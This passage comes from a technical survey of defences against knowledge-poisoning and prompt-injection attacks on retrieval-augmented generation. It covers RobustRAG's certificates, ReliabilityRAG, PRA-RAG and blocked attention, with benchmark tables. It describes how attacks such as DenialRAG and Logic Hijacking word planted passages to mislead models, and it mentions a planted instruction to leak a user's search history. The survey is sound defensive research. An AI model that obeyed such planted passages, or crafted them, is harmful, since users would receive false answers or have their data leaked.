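For each group, the model then continues the same partial answer. Suppose the answer so far is "Mount". With each of six clean groups, the model gives "Everest" a probability of 0.9, for a total of 5.4. With the one group that contains a planted passage, it gives "Fuji" a probability of 1. If "Fuji" gets no probability from the other groups, the gap between the totals is 4.4 and RobustRAG writes "Everest". A planted passage can't add more than 1 to any total, however persuasive it is.

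For short answers, Xiang and colleagues set η to 0, so the method always picks the top token. For biographies, they set it to 1 to favour quality or 4 to favour robustness. The fallback works better in long text, because sentence structure alone often determines the next word.

This method needs the model's next-token probabilities. Xiang and colleagues didn't run it on GPT-3.5 because OpenAI's API would have returned probabilities for only one token per call, so they would have needed a new call for every group at every step.

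### The certificate

Unlike tests against known attacks, a certificate can rule out a better attack, because it covers every possible set of planted passages up to a fixed number. When k′ planted passages enter the top k, they push out the k′ lowest-ranked benign ones and leave the others unchanged. Certifying the final answer then means checking every way that k′ unknown answers could change it when combined with the answers from the k − k′ known passages.

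With majority voting, the condition is simple:

certified if votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up > k′

Suppose the attacker plants one passage among ten, and the nine honest passages give five votes to Everest, three to K2 and one abstention. The lead is two, so Everest still wins five to four if the planted vote goes to K2. If the honest votes were five to four, one planted vote could create a tie. The certificate then gives no guarantee, although most attacks might still fail.

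The keyword method has a more complicated certificate, because an attacker can affect the answer without adding a new word. Let j be the number of planted passages that produce an answer instead of an abstention, and let n now count only the honest answers. The threshold is t = min(α × (n + j), β), and each keyword falls into one of three groups according to its count in the honest answers:

- **Always kept:** the count is at least t. Planted answers can't lower it.
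- **Never kept:** the count is below t − j. Even if every planted answer contains the word, it falls short.
- **Attacker-decided:** the count is at least t − j but below t. The word survives only if enough planted answers include it.

The settings are again α = 0.3 and β = 3, with one planted passage and nine honest ones. Six honest answers name Everest, two of those also mention Nepal, and the other three are abstentions. If the planted passage produces an answer, the threshold t is 2.1. "Everest" has an honest count of 6, so it is always kept. "Fuji" has no honest support, so its count is at most 1 and it is always removed. "Nepal" has an honest count of 2, so the attacker can keep it by including it in the planted answer or remove it by leaving it out. If the planted passage produces an abstention instead, t is 1.8 and "Nepal" is kept.

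The attacker can therefore produce only two keyword lists, one with "Nepal" and one without. The certification procedure runs the final call on both and certifies the question only if both replies name Everest. Because the keywords are sorted alphabetically, each set produces only one prompt. In general, the procedure tries every subset of the attacker-decided keywords. With more than 15 of them, there could be over 32,768 prompts, so it counts the question as uncertified.

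This reasoning works only if t is greater than j. Otherwise, a word that appears only in planted answers can survive, and there is no limit to the words an attacker might invent. At α = 0.2, four honest answers and one planted answer give a threshold of 1, so "Fuji" survives with a count of 1. The procedure in the current paper builds its lists only from words in the honest answers and doesn't check for this case. Xiang and colleagues don't mention whether the code behind their results checks for it, so anyone who reimplements the procedure should add the check.

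To certify the decoding method, the procedure compares the top two token totals from the honest passages. Each planted passage can add at most 1 to either total, so the gap can change by at most k′. If the gap exceeds η + k′, the attacker cannot change the top token. With a smaller gap, the attacker may be able to force the no-passage token, so the procedure follows both continuations. If the gap is too small to exclude other tokens, certification fails. With η at 0 and one planted passage, the gap must exceed 1 at every token in the answer. When η is at least k′, an attacker can never insert a token of their own, but much of the answer may come from the model's memory.

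### What is proved, and for which questions

A certified question is one that RobustRAG answers correctly whatever the k′ planted passages contain and wherever they rank. Certified accuracy is the share of such questions in a test set. An uncertified question isn't necessarily vulnerable, because the certification procedure may have stopped without reaching a conclusion, or the model may answer the question wrongly even without an attack.

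An operator can't check a live answer this way, because the procedure requires the clean passages and the correct answer, and the operator has neither when a user asks a question. Certified accuracy is measured on a test set and could be higher or lower on a different collection. The proof also requires a model that always gives the same output for the same prompt. GPT-3.5 didn't, so Xiang and colleagues averaged its results over five runs.

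An answer counts as correct if it contains the reference answer, so "Everest or Fuji" would pass if the reference were "Everest". The certificate therefore guarantees that the reply contains the right answer, but not that it leaves out the attacker's.

### Results with one planted passage in ten

Xiang and colleagues used 100 questions from each dataset and ten Google Search passages per question, with each passage in its own group. The table gives certified accuracy against one planted passage of any kind and attack success for a PoisonedRAG-style passage that repeated its false claim ten times. The keyword settings were α = 0.2 and β = 3.

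| Model and dataset | No defence: clean accuracy / attack success | Keyword method: clean / certified / attack success | Decoding method: clean / certified / attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, RealtimeQA | 69% / 80% | 71% / 38% / 15% | 62% / 37% / 11% |
| Mistral 7B, NQ | 61% / 37% | 61% / 26% / 12% | 62% / 29% / 7% |
| Llama 2 7B, RealtimeQA | 61% / 76% | 64% / 34% / 11% | 61% / 31% / 3% |
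| Llama 2 7B, NQ | 57% / 38% | 56% / 31% / 9% | 53% / 36% / 5% |

On RealtimeQA with Mistral, the keyword method answered 71% of questions correctly, slightly more than undefended RAG. Under the PoisonedRAG-style attack, its robust accuracy was 72%. Its certified accuracy was 38%, which means no attack with one planted passage can push accuracy below that, but the tests don't show how close a determined attacker could get. The 38% guarantee is still a real gain, because undefended RAG can't guarantee any answer.

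Certified accuracy was much higher for multiple-choice questions, because there are no keywords to manipulate. With Mistral, majority voting had a clean accuracy of 81% and a certified accuracy of 71%, and certified accuracy stayed above 50% even with three planted passages out of ten.

These figures assume that the attacker adds a passage that displaces the lowest-ranked benign one. Someone who can edit existing pages, such as an employee with access to the company wiki, could instead replace the most useful passage. Against one edited passage, Mistral's certified accuracy fell from 71% to 59% on the multiple-choice questions. On RealtimeQA, it fell from 38% to 28% with keywords and from 37% to 23% with decoding.

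In the first version of the paper, Xiang and colleagues set α to 0.3 instead of 0.2. For the keyword method on RealtimeQA with Mistral, they reported a clean accuracy of 59%, a certified accuracy of 45% and an attack success rate of 7%. The current settings raise clean accuracy by 12 points but lower certified accuracy by 7, and the known attack succeeds about twice as often. The threshold probably accounts for much of the difference, because a lone planted word survives among up to five answers at 0.2 but only among up to three at 0.3. An operator who expects few attacks would do better with the current settings.

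### Useful passages must outnumber planted ones

Xiang and colleagues require more benign passages that help answer the question than planted ones. This is stricter than the usual assumption that fewer than half of the retrieved passages are planted.

Suppose the top ten contains two Fuji passages, two Everest passages and six about mountaineering. Eight of the ten are benign, but the model abstains on the six mountaineering passages, so Fuji and Everest tie at two answers each. The corruption rate is 20%, the same as if all eight benign passages had named Everest.

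Xiang and colleagues don't use the model's own knowledge to break such a tie, arguing that a system that could rely on it wouldn't need retrieval. They also rule out search rank and timestamps, because attackers can manipulate both.

Meeting the condition isn't always enough for RobustRAG. Three Everest answers outnumber two Fuji answers, but at α = 0.3 the threshold is 1.5, so RobustRAG keeps both names. The model then has to choose between them, as it did when the count was three against three.

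The condition also limits how far the results apply. A web search for a popular question often returns several pages that give the answer, but most NQ questions have only one such passage in the standard Wikipedia collection. One planted passage is therefore enough for a tie.

Unpoisoned passages can also agree on a wrong answer. If eight old documents give a travel limit of £60 and one new document gives £80, isolation returns £60. It treats a genuine correction that appears in only one passage the same way as a planted one.

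### Questions that need two passages

Isolation assumes that each group can answer the question without the others. HotpotQA contains many questions for which this is false. One asks what government post was held by the actress who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. A passage about the film identifies the actress as Shirley Temple, and a passage about Temple gives her post. A model that reads only the first won't find the post, and a model that reads only the second may have no reason to connect Temple with Corliss Archer. Both should reply "I don't know", which leaves no answers to count.

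Kumar (2026), in *Verification Without Sufficiency*, measured how much is lost this way. A model trained to judge whether one text supports another scored passages from HotpotQA on how well they supported the correct answer. It gave a single relevant passage an average probability of 0.10, and both relevant passages together 0.56. One relevant passage paired with an irrelevant one received only 0.13. The experiments concerned filters that check each passage separately, but RobustRAG gives the model the same incomplete evidence.

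Larger groups would help only if the two relevant passages were ranked next to each other, and they often aren't. The question names the film but not Temple, so the search finds the film passage much more easily. Across 543 questions of this type, ranking by similarity to the question placed the passage about the subject it names above an irrelevant passage 93% of the time, and the passage containing the answer above an irrelevant one 80% of the time.

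Xiang and colleagues suggest breaking such a question into simpler ones, such as who played Corliss Archer and then which post Shirley Temple held, and running RobustRAG on each. How well this works depends on the quality of the smaller questions. On MuSiQue, Kumar found that when the checking model used the original question, it could barely tell relevant passages from irrelevant ones for the later steps (an AUC of 0.55). Using the dataset's own smaller questions raised the AUC to 0.84, but using those written by a 7-billion-parameter model raised it only to 0.64. Errors can also carry over, because if an attacker gets the wrong actress through the first step, the second step will look up the wrong person.

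The loss of accuracy in practice is large but not total. *RAGSentinel* (2026), which describes a later filter, reports tests of RobustRAG on HotpotQA with Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Clean accuracy was 55% to 57% with RobustRAG and 71% to 76% without it. Some of the questions probably need only one passage, and the models can answer others from memory.

Attacks also work better on these questions. In the same tests, one PoisonedRAG passage among ten succeeded against RobustRAG on 23% to 34% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 6% to 18% on NQ. The falling threshold is a likely cause, because if most honest passages lead to abstentions, few other answers compete with the planted one and its keywords pass the threshold.

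### Accuracy without an attack

In tests by Xiang and colleagues, RobustRAG reduced clean accuracy only slightly on short questions. Later tests found larger losses, including tests on small models in which Choudhary and colleagues compared RobustRAG with their attention filter. Their figures for Mistral resemble those in the first version of the RobustRAG paper, so they may have used its stricter threshold. With a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the keyword method lowered accuracy on RealtimeQA from 56% to 41%, but with Llama 3.1 8B on the multiple-choice questions, RobustRAG raised accuracy from 44% to 61%.

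Long answers lose more quality under these defences. When Xiang and colleagues had another model grade biographies out of 100, undefended Mistral scored 78, the keyword method 65, and the decoding method 71 at the setting that favours quality. In *ReliabilityRAG*, Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), three of whom also worked on RobustRAG, attribute such losses to the combining step, because reducing answers to keywords or token probabilities discards much of their content. ReliabilityRAG checks the separate answers for contradictions and takes search rank into account.

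Larger groups can partly remedy the loss of clean accuracy. With the decoding method on RealtimeQA, Mistral lost seven points of clean accuracy with one passage per group and none with three. Certified accuracy was lower with groups of three because there were only four groups, but it stayed above zero.

### One model call per group

With ten groups, the keyword method makes eleven model calls, ten for the separate answers and one for the final answer. The time rises less than elevenfold because each of the first ten calls covers only one passage and they can run at the same time. On one high-end AI chip, Mistral took between 1.2 and 3.7 times as long with RobustRAG as without it. For short questions, the longest average with RobustRAG was 1.68 seconds, compared with 0.46 for undefended RAG.

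The gap was larger in the *RAGSentinel* tests, at 2.4 to 3.6 seconds per question against about 0.5 without a defence. An operator who pays a provider for each call also pays for the instructions and worked examples repeated in each group's prompt. These examples accounted for much of the delay in the tests by Xiang and colleagues. Going from one example to four raised the decoding method's time from 0.51 to 1.32 seconds but barely slowed undefended RAG.

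### Whether isolation needs to identify poison

RobustRAG does not rely on identifying poison, although *Cordon-MAS* says it shares the premise of filtering and detection, that a system can identify poison and neutralise it in time. RobustRAG has no step that judges whether a passage is planted, and its certificate holds even if planted passages can't be told from honest ones. It assumes instead that planted passages are few and that enough useful ones remain.

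RobustRAG's keyword threshold neutralises a planted word when it removes it, because the model that writes the final answer never sees that word. The threshold depends only on counts, so it makes no difference whether a model noticed something suspicious if it followed it anyway. But if the planted word survives the threshold, RobustRAG has no further defence. The final model receives both "Everest" and "Fuji", without the passages or counts that might have helped it choose between them.

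Isolation also leaves a model to read the planted passage in full, with no honest passage beside it for comparison, and that model may follow any instructions in it. RobustRAG treats the answer from that passage's group as lost, which is tolerable when the only output is a vote. Voting doesn't always contain the damage, though. In the *Cordon-MAS* tests, Confundo, an attack designed to survive the whole retrieval pipeline, still succeeded against RobustRAG on 14% of questions on average.

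The vote limit doesn't apply if the model can do more than write an answer. Xiang and colleagues give the example of a planted instruction to send the user's search history to the attacker. If the model could send messages while processing each group of passages, a single call that followed the instruction would leak the history before RobustRAG counted any answers. An operator who uses isolation therefore has to ensure that the separate calls can only return text.

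## Isolation by rank, by sampling and by blocked attention

Three later designs address weaknesses of RobustRAG, which has no good way to settle a tie, loses much of each answer's content and needs many model calls. ReliabilityRAG settles ties by search rank and gives the model whole passages for its final answer. PRA-RAG compares groups of passages without answering from them. Sparse Document Attention keeps the passages separate within a single model call.

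### ReliabilityRAG: the largest set of passages that agree

Shen and colleagues start with separate answers, as RobustRAG does, but use them only to choose passages.

1. The model answers from each passage separately. The system drops any passage that leads to "I don't know".
2. A smaller model, trained to recognise contradictions, compares every pair of answers. The system links two passages if the probability of a contradiction is at least 0.5.
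3. The system finds the largest set of passages with no links between them, called a maximum independent set. If several sets are equally large, it compares their highest-ranked passages, then the next highest, and picks the set that comes out ahead.
4. The model answers again from the full text of the chosen passages.

Suppose the top five passages for the mountain question are numbered by rank, with passages 1 to 3 naming Everest and passages 4 and 5, both planted, naming Fuji. If the checker catches every contradiction, the largest consistent set is {1, 2, 3}. If it misses that passage 5 contradicts passages 1 and 2, then {1, 2, 5} is equally large. The tie goes to {1, 2, 3} because passage 3 outranks passage 5, so the model still receives only Everest passages.

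Keeping the full text helps most with long answers. When GPT-4o-mini wrote biographies without an attack, ReliabilityRAG scored 80 out of 100, compared with 61 for RobustRAG's keyword method and 81 for undefended RAG. With ten passages, ReliabilityRAG and the keyword method each make eleven calls to the main model. Mistral 7B took a median of 0.61 seconds per question with ReliabilityRAG, compared with 0.17 without a defence.

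The table gives accuracy with no attack, with one planted passage at rank 1, and with one planted passage at rank 10. Each question had ten passages, and the planted passage repeated its false claim ten times.

| Model and dataset | No defence | RobustRAG (keywords) | ReliabilityRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, RealtimeQA | 64% / 43% / 17% | 56% / 53% / 55% | 70% / 70% / 70% |
| Mistral 7B, NQ | 56% / 56% / 42% | 46% / 44% / 44% | 60% / 57% / 58% |
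| GPT-4o-mini, RealtimeQA | 77% / 45% / 55% | 71% / 67% / 68% | 76% / 70% / 76% |
| GPT-4o-mini, NQ | 67% / 59% / 64% | 60% / 58% / 59% | 66% / 64% / 66% |

### What the contradiction check guarantees

If the checker never errs, the benign passages all agree, and fewer than half of the passages are planted, the chosen set contains every benign passage and no planted ones. This is because the benign passages form a consistent set with more than half of the total. A planted passage contradicts every benign one, so any consistent set that includes it can contain only planted passages and must be smaller.

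This is close to RobustRAG's useful-majority condition, because the count covers only passages that lead to an answer. Search rank matters only when sets tie.

Shen and colleagues prove a weaker result for a checker that makes mistakes. If at most a fifth of the passages are planted and its error rates stay below set limits, the chance of selecting a planted passage shrinks exponentially as the number of passages grows. In simulations with ten passages, that chance stayed near zero with up to about three planted passages, even when the checker missed 20% or 40% of the contradictions between benign and planted answers.

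The proof assumes that the checker's errors are independent, which is doubtful against an attacker. A planted passage worded to avoid looking contradictory could get past all the comparisons at once. Shen and colleagues tested such an attack, using a planted passage whose answer allowed for both the right and the wrong one. With Mistral on RealtimeQA, the attack increased the selection of a planted top-ranked passage from 61% to 72% of questions. Accuracy didn't fall, because the final call usually returned the answer in the benign passages.

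They also reversed a random half of the checker's verdicts, which makes its output worthless. Under an attack that planted an instruction at rank 10, Mistral still answered 51% of RealtimeQA questions correctly, compared with 60% with an intact checker and 12% for undefended RAG. Much of the protection in that test must therefore come from other steps, probably dropping irrelevant passages and passing on a smaller set.

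The isolation also ends before the final call, which puts the chosen passages back into one prompt. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that a passage could look harmless alone but have a different effect when combined with others, as happens in Zhang and colleagues' InceptionRAG attack.

### When the attacker holds the top rank

Suppose the attacker's two Fuji passages are at ranks 1 and 5, with Everest passages at 2 and 3 and a mountaineering passage at 4. The model abstains on the mountaineering passage, which leaves the sets {1, 5} and {2, 3}. Passage 1 outranks passage 2, so the system includes only the two Fuji passages in the final call. RobustRAG would have kept both names and let the model choose between them. If the Everest passages had been at ranks 1 and 2, the same rule would have removed both Fuji passages.

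The design therefore assumes that high ranks are harder to poison than low ones. Shen and colleagues argue that this holds for web search, because search engines have spent more than two decades fighting attempts to manipulate their rankings. Their tests don't check this assumption, because the researchers chose the planted passage's rank. They also re-sorted Google's results with a relevance model, so the ranks reflect how well a passage matches the question rather than how trustworthy a search engine rates the site.

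In a company's document collection, ranking by similarity probably favours the attacker, who can write a passage to match the question. Shen and colleagues suggest using other signals there, such as the author's seniority or how often staff open a document.

Rank matters even more in the version for large result sets. With 50 passages, checking every subset would take too long, so the system draws 20 samples of two passages, generates an answer from each, and looks for the largest consistent set among the 20 answers. A passage's chance of selection falls by 10% with each step down the ranking. The top passage appears in about 19% of samples, and the fiftieth in about 0.1%.

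Shen and colleagues prove that if planted passages hold 10% of the total weight, roughly the share of the top passage, at least half of the 20 samples will be free of poison with at least 97.9% probability. Yet in the RealtimeQA test with Mistral, the planted passage was among those finally selected on 61% of questions when it ranked first, 12% when it ranked twenty-fifth and 1% when it ranked last. This is probably because only 26% of the retrieved passages contained the right answer, so most clean samples led to abstentions and few remained to outvote the poisoned ones. The attack succeeded on about 22% of questions when the planted passage ranked first and 1% when it ranked last. When the passage ranked first, the attack succeeded more often against this defence than against RobustRAG.

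Rank can't help once planted passages form the larger consistent set. In *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*, Li, Guo and Xu (2026) tested RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG in October 2026 with Qwen2.5 7B on NQ, using up to three planted passages per question and five retrieved. The two defences gave the same results on short answers, because short answers tend either to match or to contradict each other, so the largest consistent set is the passages that give the most common answer. The attack succeeded on 23% of questions when one planted passage reached the top five, 52% with two and 59% with three. All three reached the top five on 53% of the attacked questions.

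Across all questions with at least one planted passage in the top five, the defences cut attack success only from 58% to 51%. They also lowered clean accuracy from 33% to 22%, which is a poor trade-off for an operator who faces coordinated attacks.

### PRA-RAG: comparing subsets without answering from them

Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-RAG*, a group that overlaps with the one behind RevPRAG, avoid the separate answers altogether. Their method works on embeddings:

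1. It retrieves eight passages and lists every subset of three, which gives 56 subsets.
2. It turns each passage into a vector and joins the three vectors of each subset into a longer one.
3. It measures the angle between every pair of subsets and finds the one that sits at the centre of the tightest cluster containing more than half of them.
4. It averages the vectors of the three passages in that subset, giving more weight to those closer to the question, and feeds the average to the model in place of the text.

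An open model therefore generates text only once, whereas answering from each subset would take 56 calls before the results could be combined. Closed models such as GPT-3.5 don't accept vectors, so Llama 3 8B first turns the average back into text, for a total of two generations.

The method was still slow despite needing fewer generations. With Mistral 7B, it took about six seconds per question with eight passages and more than a minute with sixteen, because the number of subsets rises from 56 to 560. Sampling 200 subsets cut the time for sixteen passages to about 12 seconds. RobustRAG took 26 to 27 seconds in the same tests, far longer than Xiang and colleagues measured, so the comparison may depend heavily on how each system was set up.

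The condition that replaces the useful majority is that more than half of the subsets contain no planted passage. With K passages, ε of them planted, and subsets of size n, this means:

C(K − ε, n) > ½ × C(K, n)

where C(K, n) is the number of ways to choose n passages from K. With eight passages and one planted, 35 of the 56 subsets are clean. With two planted, only 20 are, and the condition fails.

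| Passages retrieved | Subsets of three | Most planted passages allowed | Corruption rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 56 | 1 | 12.5% |
| 12 | 220 | 2 | 17% |
| 16 | 560 | 3 | 19% |
| 20 | 1,140 | 3 | 15% |

The limit is well below half because a single planted passage contaminates every subset it belongs to. Larger subsets lower the limit further. With twelve passages in subsets of five, the method tolerates only one planted passage.

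### A bound on the evidence, not on the answer

Under this condition, PRA-RAG limits how far an attacker can move the chosen subset's vector. Let R be the radius of a cluster around the original choice that would still contain more than half of the subsets after the attacker replaced any ε passages. The original choice and the choice under attack are then at most an angle of 2R apart, because each is the centre of a cluster holding a majority of the subsets, and any two majorities share at least one member. The practical version searches for the centre approximately, which raises the bound to 3R.

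Unlike RobustRAG's certificate, the bound can't certify that the answer stays correct, because it covers only the evidence the model receives. It is also loose, averaging 1.37 radians (about 78 degrees) with Mistral and 1.91 radians (about 109 degrees) with Vicuna 7B on MS-MARCO under PoisonedRAG. Two vectors at 90 degrees have a cosine similarity of zero, so the guarantee allows the evidence to change almost completely.

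Tan and colleagues' method relies more on a second assumption. They write that it doesn't require clean and planted passages to be separable, but in their appendix they assume that subsets containing poison lie outside the main cluster by some margin. Without that margin, a subset with a Fuji passage could be the centre. The honest and planted travel-limit passages, which differ only in the figure, would have almost identical vectors.

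PRA-RAG's best-known result is an accuracy of 71% and an attack success rate of 1% on MS-MARCO with 20% of the passages poisoned. The true corruption rate was 12.5%, because 20% of eight passages is 1.6 and the researchers rounded down to one. The detailed results don't contain the pair 71% and 1%. Against PoisonedRAG, they include 68% accuracy and 1% attack success with Vicuna, and 75% and 1% with GPT-3.5. Without a defence, Vicuna had an accuracy of 35% and an attack success rate of 33%. RobustRAG achieved 40% and 7%.

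Some of this protection comes from the averaging. When the model read the text of the three chosen passages instead of the averaged vector, attack success on NQ with Mistral rose from 1% to 9%, so the chosen subset must have included the planted passage in at least some cases. In another test, four of twenty passages were planted, which breaks the majority condition, yet attack success with Mistral stayed at or below 3%. The planted passages were probably far enough from the benign ones for the method to work outside its guarantee.

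PRA-RAG can also discard the right answer. Suppose the answer is Everest, and the top eight passages contain one on Everest, one on Fuji and six on mountaineering. Only 21 of the 56 three-passage subsets include the Everest passage, so the centre is likely to be three mountaineering passages, and the model has to answer from memory. PRA-RAG also loses accuracy on questions that need several documents. On HotpotQA with Mistral, it cut attack success to 3%, compared with 24% for RobustRAG, but its accuracy under attack was 37%, compared with 56% for RobustRAG.

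### Sparse Document Attention: one call with the passages kept apart

In an ordinary prompt, attention also runs between passages, so the model's representation of an Everest passage may already carry traces of a Fuji passage above it. Dekel, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2026), in *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention*, block this route by changing the attention mask, the table of which tokens can attend to which. A token may attend to an earlier token only if at least one of these conditions is true:

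- the earlier token is part of the instructions;
- the later token is part of the question or the answer;
- both tokens are in the same passage.

Sparse Document Attention isolates the passages from one another, but under the second condition the answer still attends to all of them, including the planted one. It produces no separate answers to count, so it neither limits how much influence one passage can have nor provides a certificate. In place of a majority condition, the design assumes that much of the harm comes from planted passages altering how the model represents the benign ones.

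Dekel and colleagues found some direct evidence for this. They computed the model's representation of one benign passage with either blocked or ordinary attention, then hid all the other passages. The average probability of the first token of the correct answer was 6.0% with blocked attention and 4.9% with ordinary attention. The difference is statistically significant but small, so it may not account for all of the improvement below. The results are for Llama 8B on 1,000 NQ questions, with planted passages made by PoisonedRAG's method and placed directly among the retrieved ones.

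| Planted passages | Corruption rate | Attack success, ordinary / blocked attention | Accuracy, ordinary / blocked attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 10% | 36% / 10% | 35% / 37% |
| 1 of 5 | 20% | 41% / 17% | 33% / 37% |
| 2 of 10 | 20% | 47% / 24% | 27% / 28% |
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 55% / 43% | 20% / 20% |
| 2 of 5 | 40% | 52% / 39% | 25% / 23% |

Blocked attention works best against a single planted passage, which similarity filters such as RAGDefender handle badly. When three of ten passages are planted, it prevents few attacks, but adding RAGDefender cut attack success from 43% to 14%. Even when attack success falls sharply, accuracy barely improves, which means many questions get a different wrong answer. The method needs no extra model calls, but the operator must be able to change the attention mask, which rules out closed models.

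Blocked attention still lets the answer draw on every passage, so questions that need two passages remain answerable, unlike in RobustRAG. Dekel and colleagues gave three models only the supporting passages for 1,000 HotpotQA questions, with no attack. Blocked attention lowered accuracy from 78% to 71% with Llama, from 78% to 75% with Qwen and from 79% to 73% with Mistral. After brief training on 1,000 examples with the new mask, accuracy rose to 92% with Llama, 79% with Qwen and 80% with Mistral. The models with ordinary attention didn't get the same training, so some of that gain may come from practice on HotpotQA and not from the mask.

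### Poison close to the benign passages

Dekel and colleagues also tested whether a planted passage's position in embedding space affects how often it succeeds. For each question they wrote five planted passages, then used either the one closest to the average of the benign passages or the one farthest from it. With one planted passage in five on NQ, the closest passage succeeded more often than the farthest with all three models. With blocked attention, the closest succeeded 23% of the time and the farthest 15% with Llama, compared with 31% and 22% with Qwen, and 33% and 23% with Mistral. With ordinary attention the gap was smaller, at 42% and 39% for Llama.

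They then split the questions by whether the planted passage was farther from the benign average than any two benign passages were from each other. With Llama and blocked attention, attacks succeeded on 8% of the questions where it was farther and 16% of the rest. Poison that resembles the benign passages therefore weakens this defence, and it also threatens PRA-RAG, which needs a margin between clean and poisoned subsets.

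Attackers can often find out which other passages a system retrieves, because many systems show users the sources behind an answer. In one test, the attacker saw the benign passages and planted one that overlapped with them. The attack succeeded on 18% of NQ questions with blocked attention and 44% with ordinary attention. Both rates were about the same as when the attacker had not seen the benign passages. However, a language model wrote the planted passages from a prompt, and nobody optimised them against the mask using the defended model's weights.

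## The defences tested against the same attacks

Defence designers usually compare their method with one or two rivals, in a setting they choose. Four experiments from 2026 are more useful for comparison, because each tested defences from at least two families against the same planted passages. Designers of new attacks ran three of them. They had no stake in which defence did best, but they wanted to show that their attack survived. Designers of a rival defence ran the fourth.

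### Confundo against TrustRAG and RobustRAG

Confundo trains a language model to write poisoned passages that still work after the system has cleaned, split, re-ranked or reworded them. Ordinary processing therefore can't be relied on to weaken poison, though the attack isn't tuned to any particular defence.

*Cordon-MAS* tested it with DeepSeek-Chat and ten fetched passages, on 50 questions from each of five datasets. Two of the datasets are new here: SciFact, a set of scientific claims to verify, and FiQA, which covers finance. An attack counted as successful if a language model judged that the answer endorsed the false claim. People checked 100 of these judgements and agreed with 98.

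| Dataset | No defence | TrustRAG | RobustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 62% | 60% | 44% |
| FiQA | 18% | 14% | 10% |
| NQ | 8% | 8% | 2% |
| MS-MARCO | 21% | 23% | 9% |
| HotpotQA | 29% | 24% | 6% |
| Mean | 27.5% | 26.0% | 14.3% |

The attack succeeded on 67 of 241 scored questions with no defence, 63 with TrustRAG and 35 with RobustRAG. TrustRAG reduced the successes by only four, while RobustRAG's isolation almost halved them. Nearly half of the undefended successes came from SciFact, where RobustRAG still gave the false answer on 22 of 50 questions (44%, with a margin of error of about 14 points either way). On NQ the attack succeeded only four times without a defence, which leaves very little room for a defence to improve the result.

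The RobustRAG in this test may not be the one Xiang and colleagues designed. The appendix doesn't give its settings but includes some of its answers. In one, both groups confirm a false claim about a drug, and in another, the final answer reports that the two groups disagree. The system therefore seems to have split the passages into two groups and merged their answers in prose, whereas Xiang and colleagues mainly put one passage in each group and counted votes or keywords. With only two groups, a single planted passage can corrupt one of the two answers, which leaves the correct answer without a majority, so the certificate doesn't apply.

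The version of TrustRAG in this test may also differ from the original. *Cordon-MAS* describes it as scoring passages by consensus, and it refused 27% of clean questions but only 12% of attacked ones. The version that Zhou and colleagues tested always gives a best answer, and it raised clean accuracy.

The number of planted passages is also unclear. The stated design has one per question, but the test's counts show an average of 151 planted passages retrieved per dataset, or about three per question. A related test with different retrieval depths gives a poisoned share of about 47%. RobustRAG's assumptions would hold at 10% but not at nearly half. The result supports isolation over filtering against this attack, but it doesn't show how well either can perform at its best.

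### DenialRAG: a passage that denies the right answer

*DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) has the widest comparison. It used 100 questions each from NQ, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO, and kept only questions that the system answered correctly without an attack. The system fetched five passages, and the attacker planted one passage of at most 100 words. An attack counted as successful if the target answer appeared anywhere in the reply.

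Earlier attacks mostly avoided mentioning the right answer, presumably because a reminder might lead the model to trust its memory. The DenialRAG passage names the right answer, falsely calls it a common mistake, and explains why people believe it. A defence that compares passages with the model's own knowledge treats a contradiction as a warning sign, but this passage gives an innocent reason for the contradiction.

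Adding clean passages did little to weaken the attack. On NQ with Mistral 7B, it succeeded on 87% of questions when the model was given only the planted passage and 93% when it was also given nineteen clean ones, a corruption rate of 5%. With Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 86% and 83%.

The next table shows attack success averaged over the three datasets and six models: Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-flash. AstuteRAG, like TrustRAG's second stage, reconciles the passages with the model's internal knowledge. The AuthChain attack cites invented authorities.

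| Attack, one planted passage | No defence | TrustRAG | AstuteRAG | RobustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 53% | 50% | 31% | 19% |
| AuthChain | 67% | 44% | 40% | 19% |
| Direct injection | 74% | 64% | 26% | 19% |
| CorruptRAG | 74% | 61% | 39% | 20% |
| DenialRAG | 76% | 44% | 47% | 18% |

The success rate against RobustRAG hardly changed from one attack to the next. One would expect this because RobustRAG relies on a vote, and once a model reading the planted passage alone accepts it, better wording doesn't help the attacker. The dataset mattered much more. Averaged over the five attacks, success against RobustRAG was 11% on MS-MARCO, 15% on NQ and 30% on HotpotQA, where a benign passage often can't answer the question by itself.

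AstuteRAG's effect varied widely between models, which its averages don't show. On GPT-5.2, it cut DenialRAG's success rate from 62–77%, depending on the dataset, to 8% on all three datasets. On DeepSeek-V4-flash it had almost no effect, as the attack's success rate on NQ was 62% with the defence and 60% without it. On Mistral 7B, the attack still succeeded on 75% to 86% of questions. The defence therefore depends on how well the particular model reconciles passages with its own knowledge.

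TrustRAG made the least difference against PoisonedRAG, reducing its success rate only from 53% to 50%. With Llama 3.1 8B on NQ, PoisonedRAG succeeded 47% of the time against TrustRAG. Zhou and colleagues measured 9% with the same model, dataset and number of passages, and 50% when they used only TrustRAG's clustering stage. The results may differ because the conflict-resolution stage contributed little in the newer test.

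Zhurekbay and colleagues don't report how often each defended system answered correctly, so some of RobustRAG's low attack success rates may reflect refusals or other wrong answers. They also left GPT-5.5, the newest model in their study, out of the defence tests. Against GPT-5.5 without a defence, DenialRAG succeeded on 31% to 44% of questions and CorruptRAG on 69% to 91%.

### Logic Hijacking: a passage that concedes the right answer

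The poisoned passage in *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) accepts the right answer as what the records used to show and presents the target answer as a later official correction. Like PURPOSE, this attack violates the assumption that poison disputes established facts.

The tests covered AstuteRAG and an isolation defence in the style of RobustRAG. They used Llama 3.1 8B, with one planted passage among five, 100 questions per dataset and a language model as judge. Each cell gives attack success on NQ, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO.

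| Attack | No defence | AstuteRAG | Isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic Hijacking | 82% / 82% / 40% | 30% / 46% / 21% | 43% / 39% / 20% |
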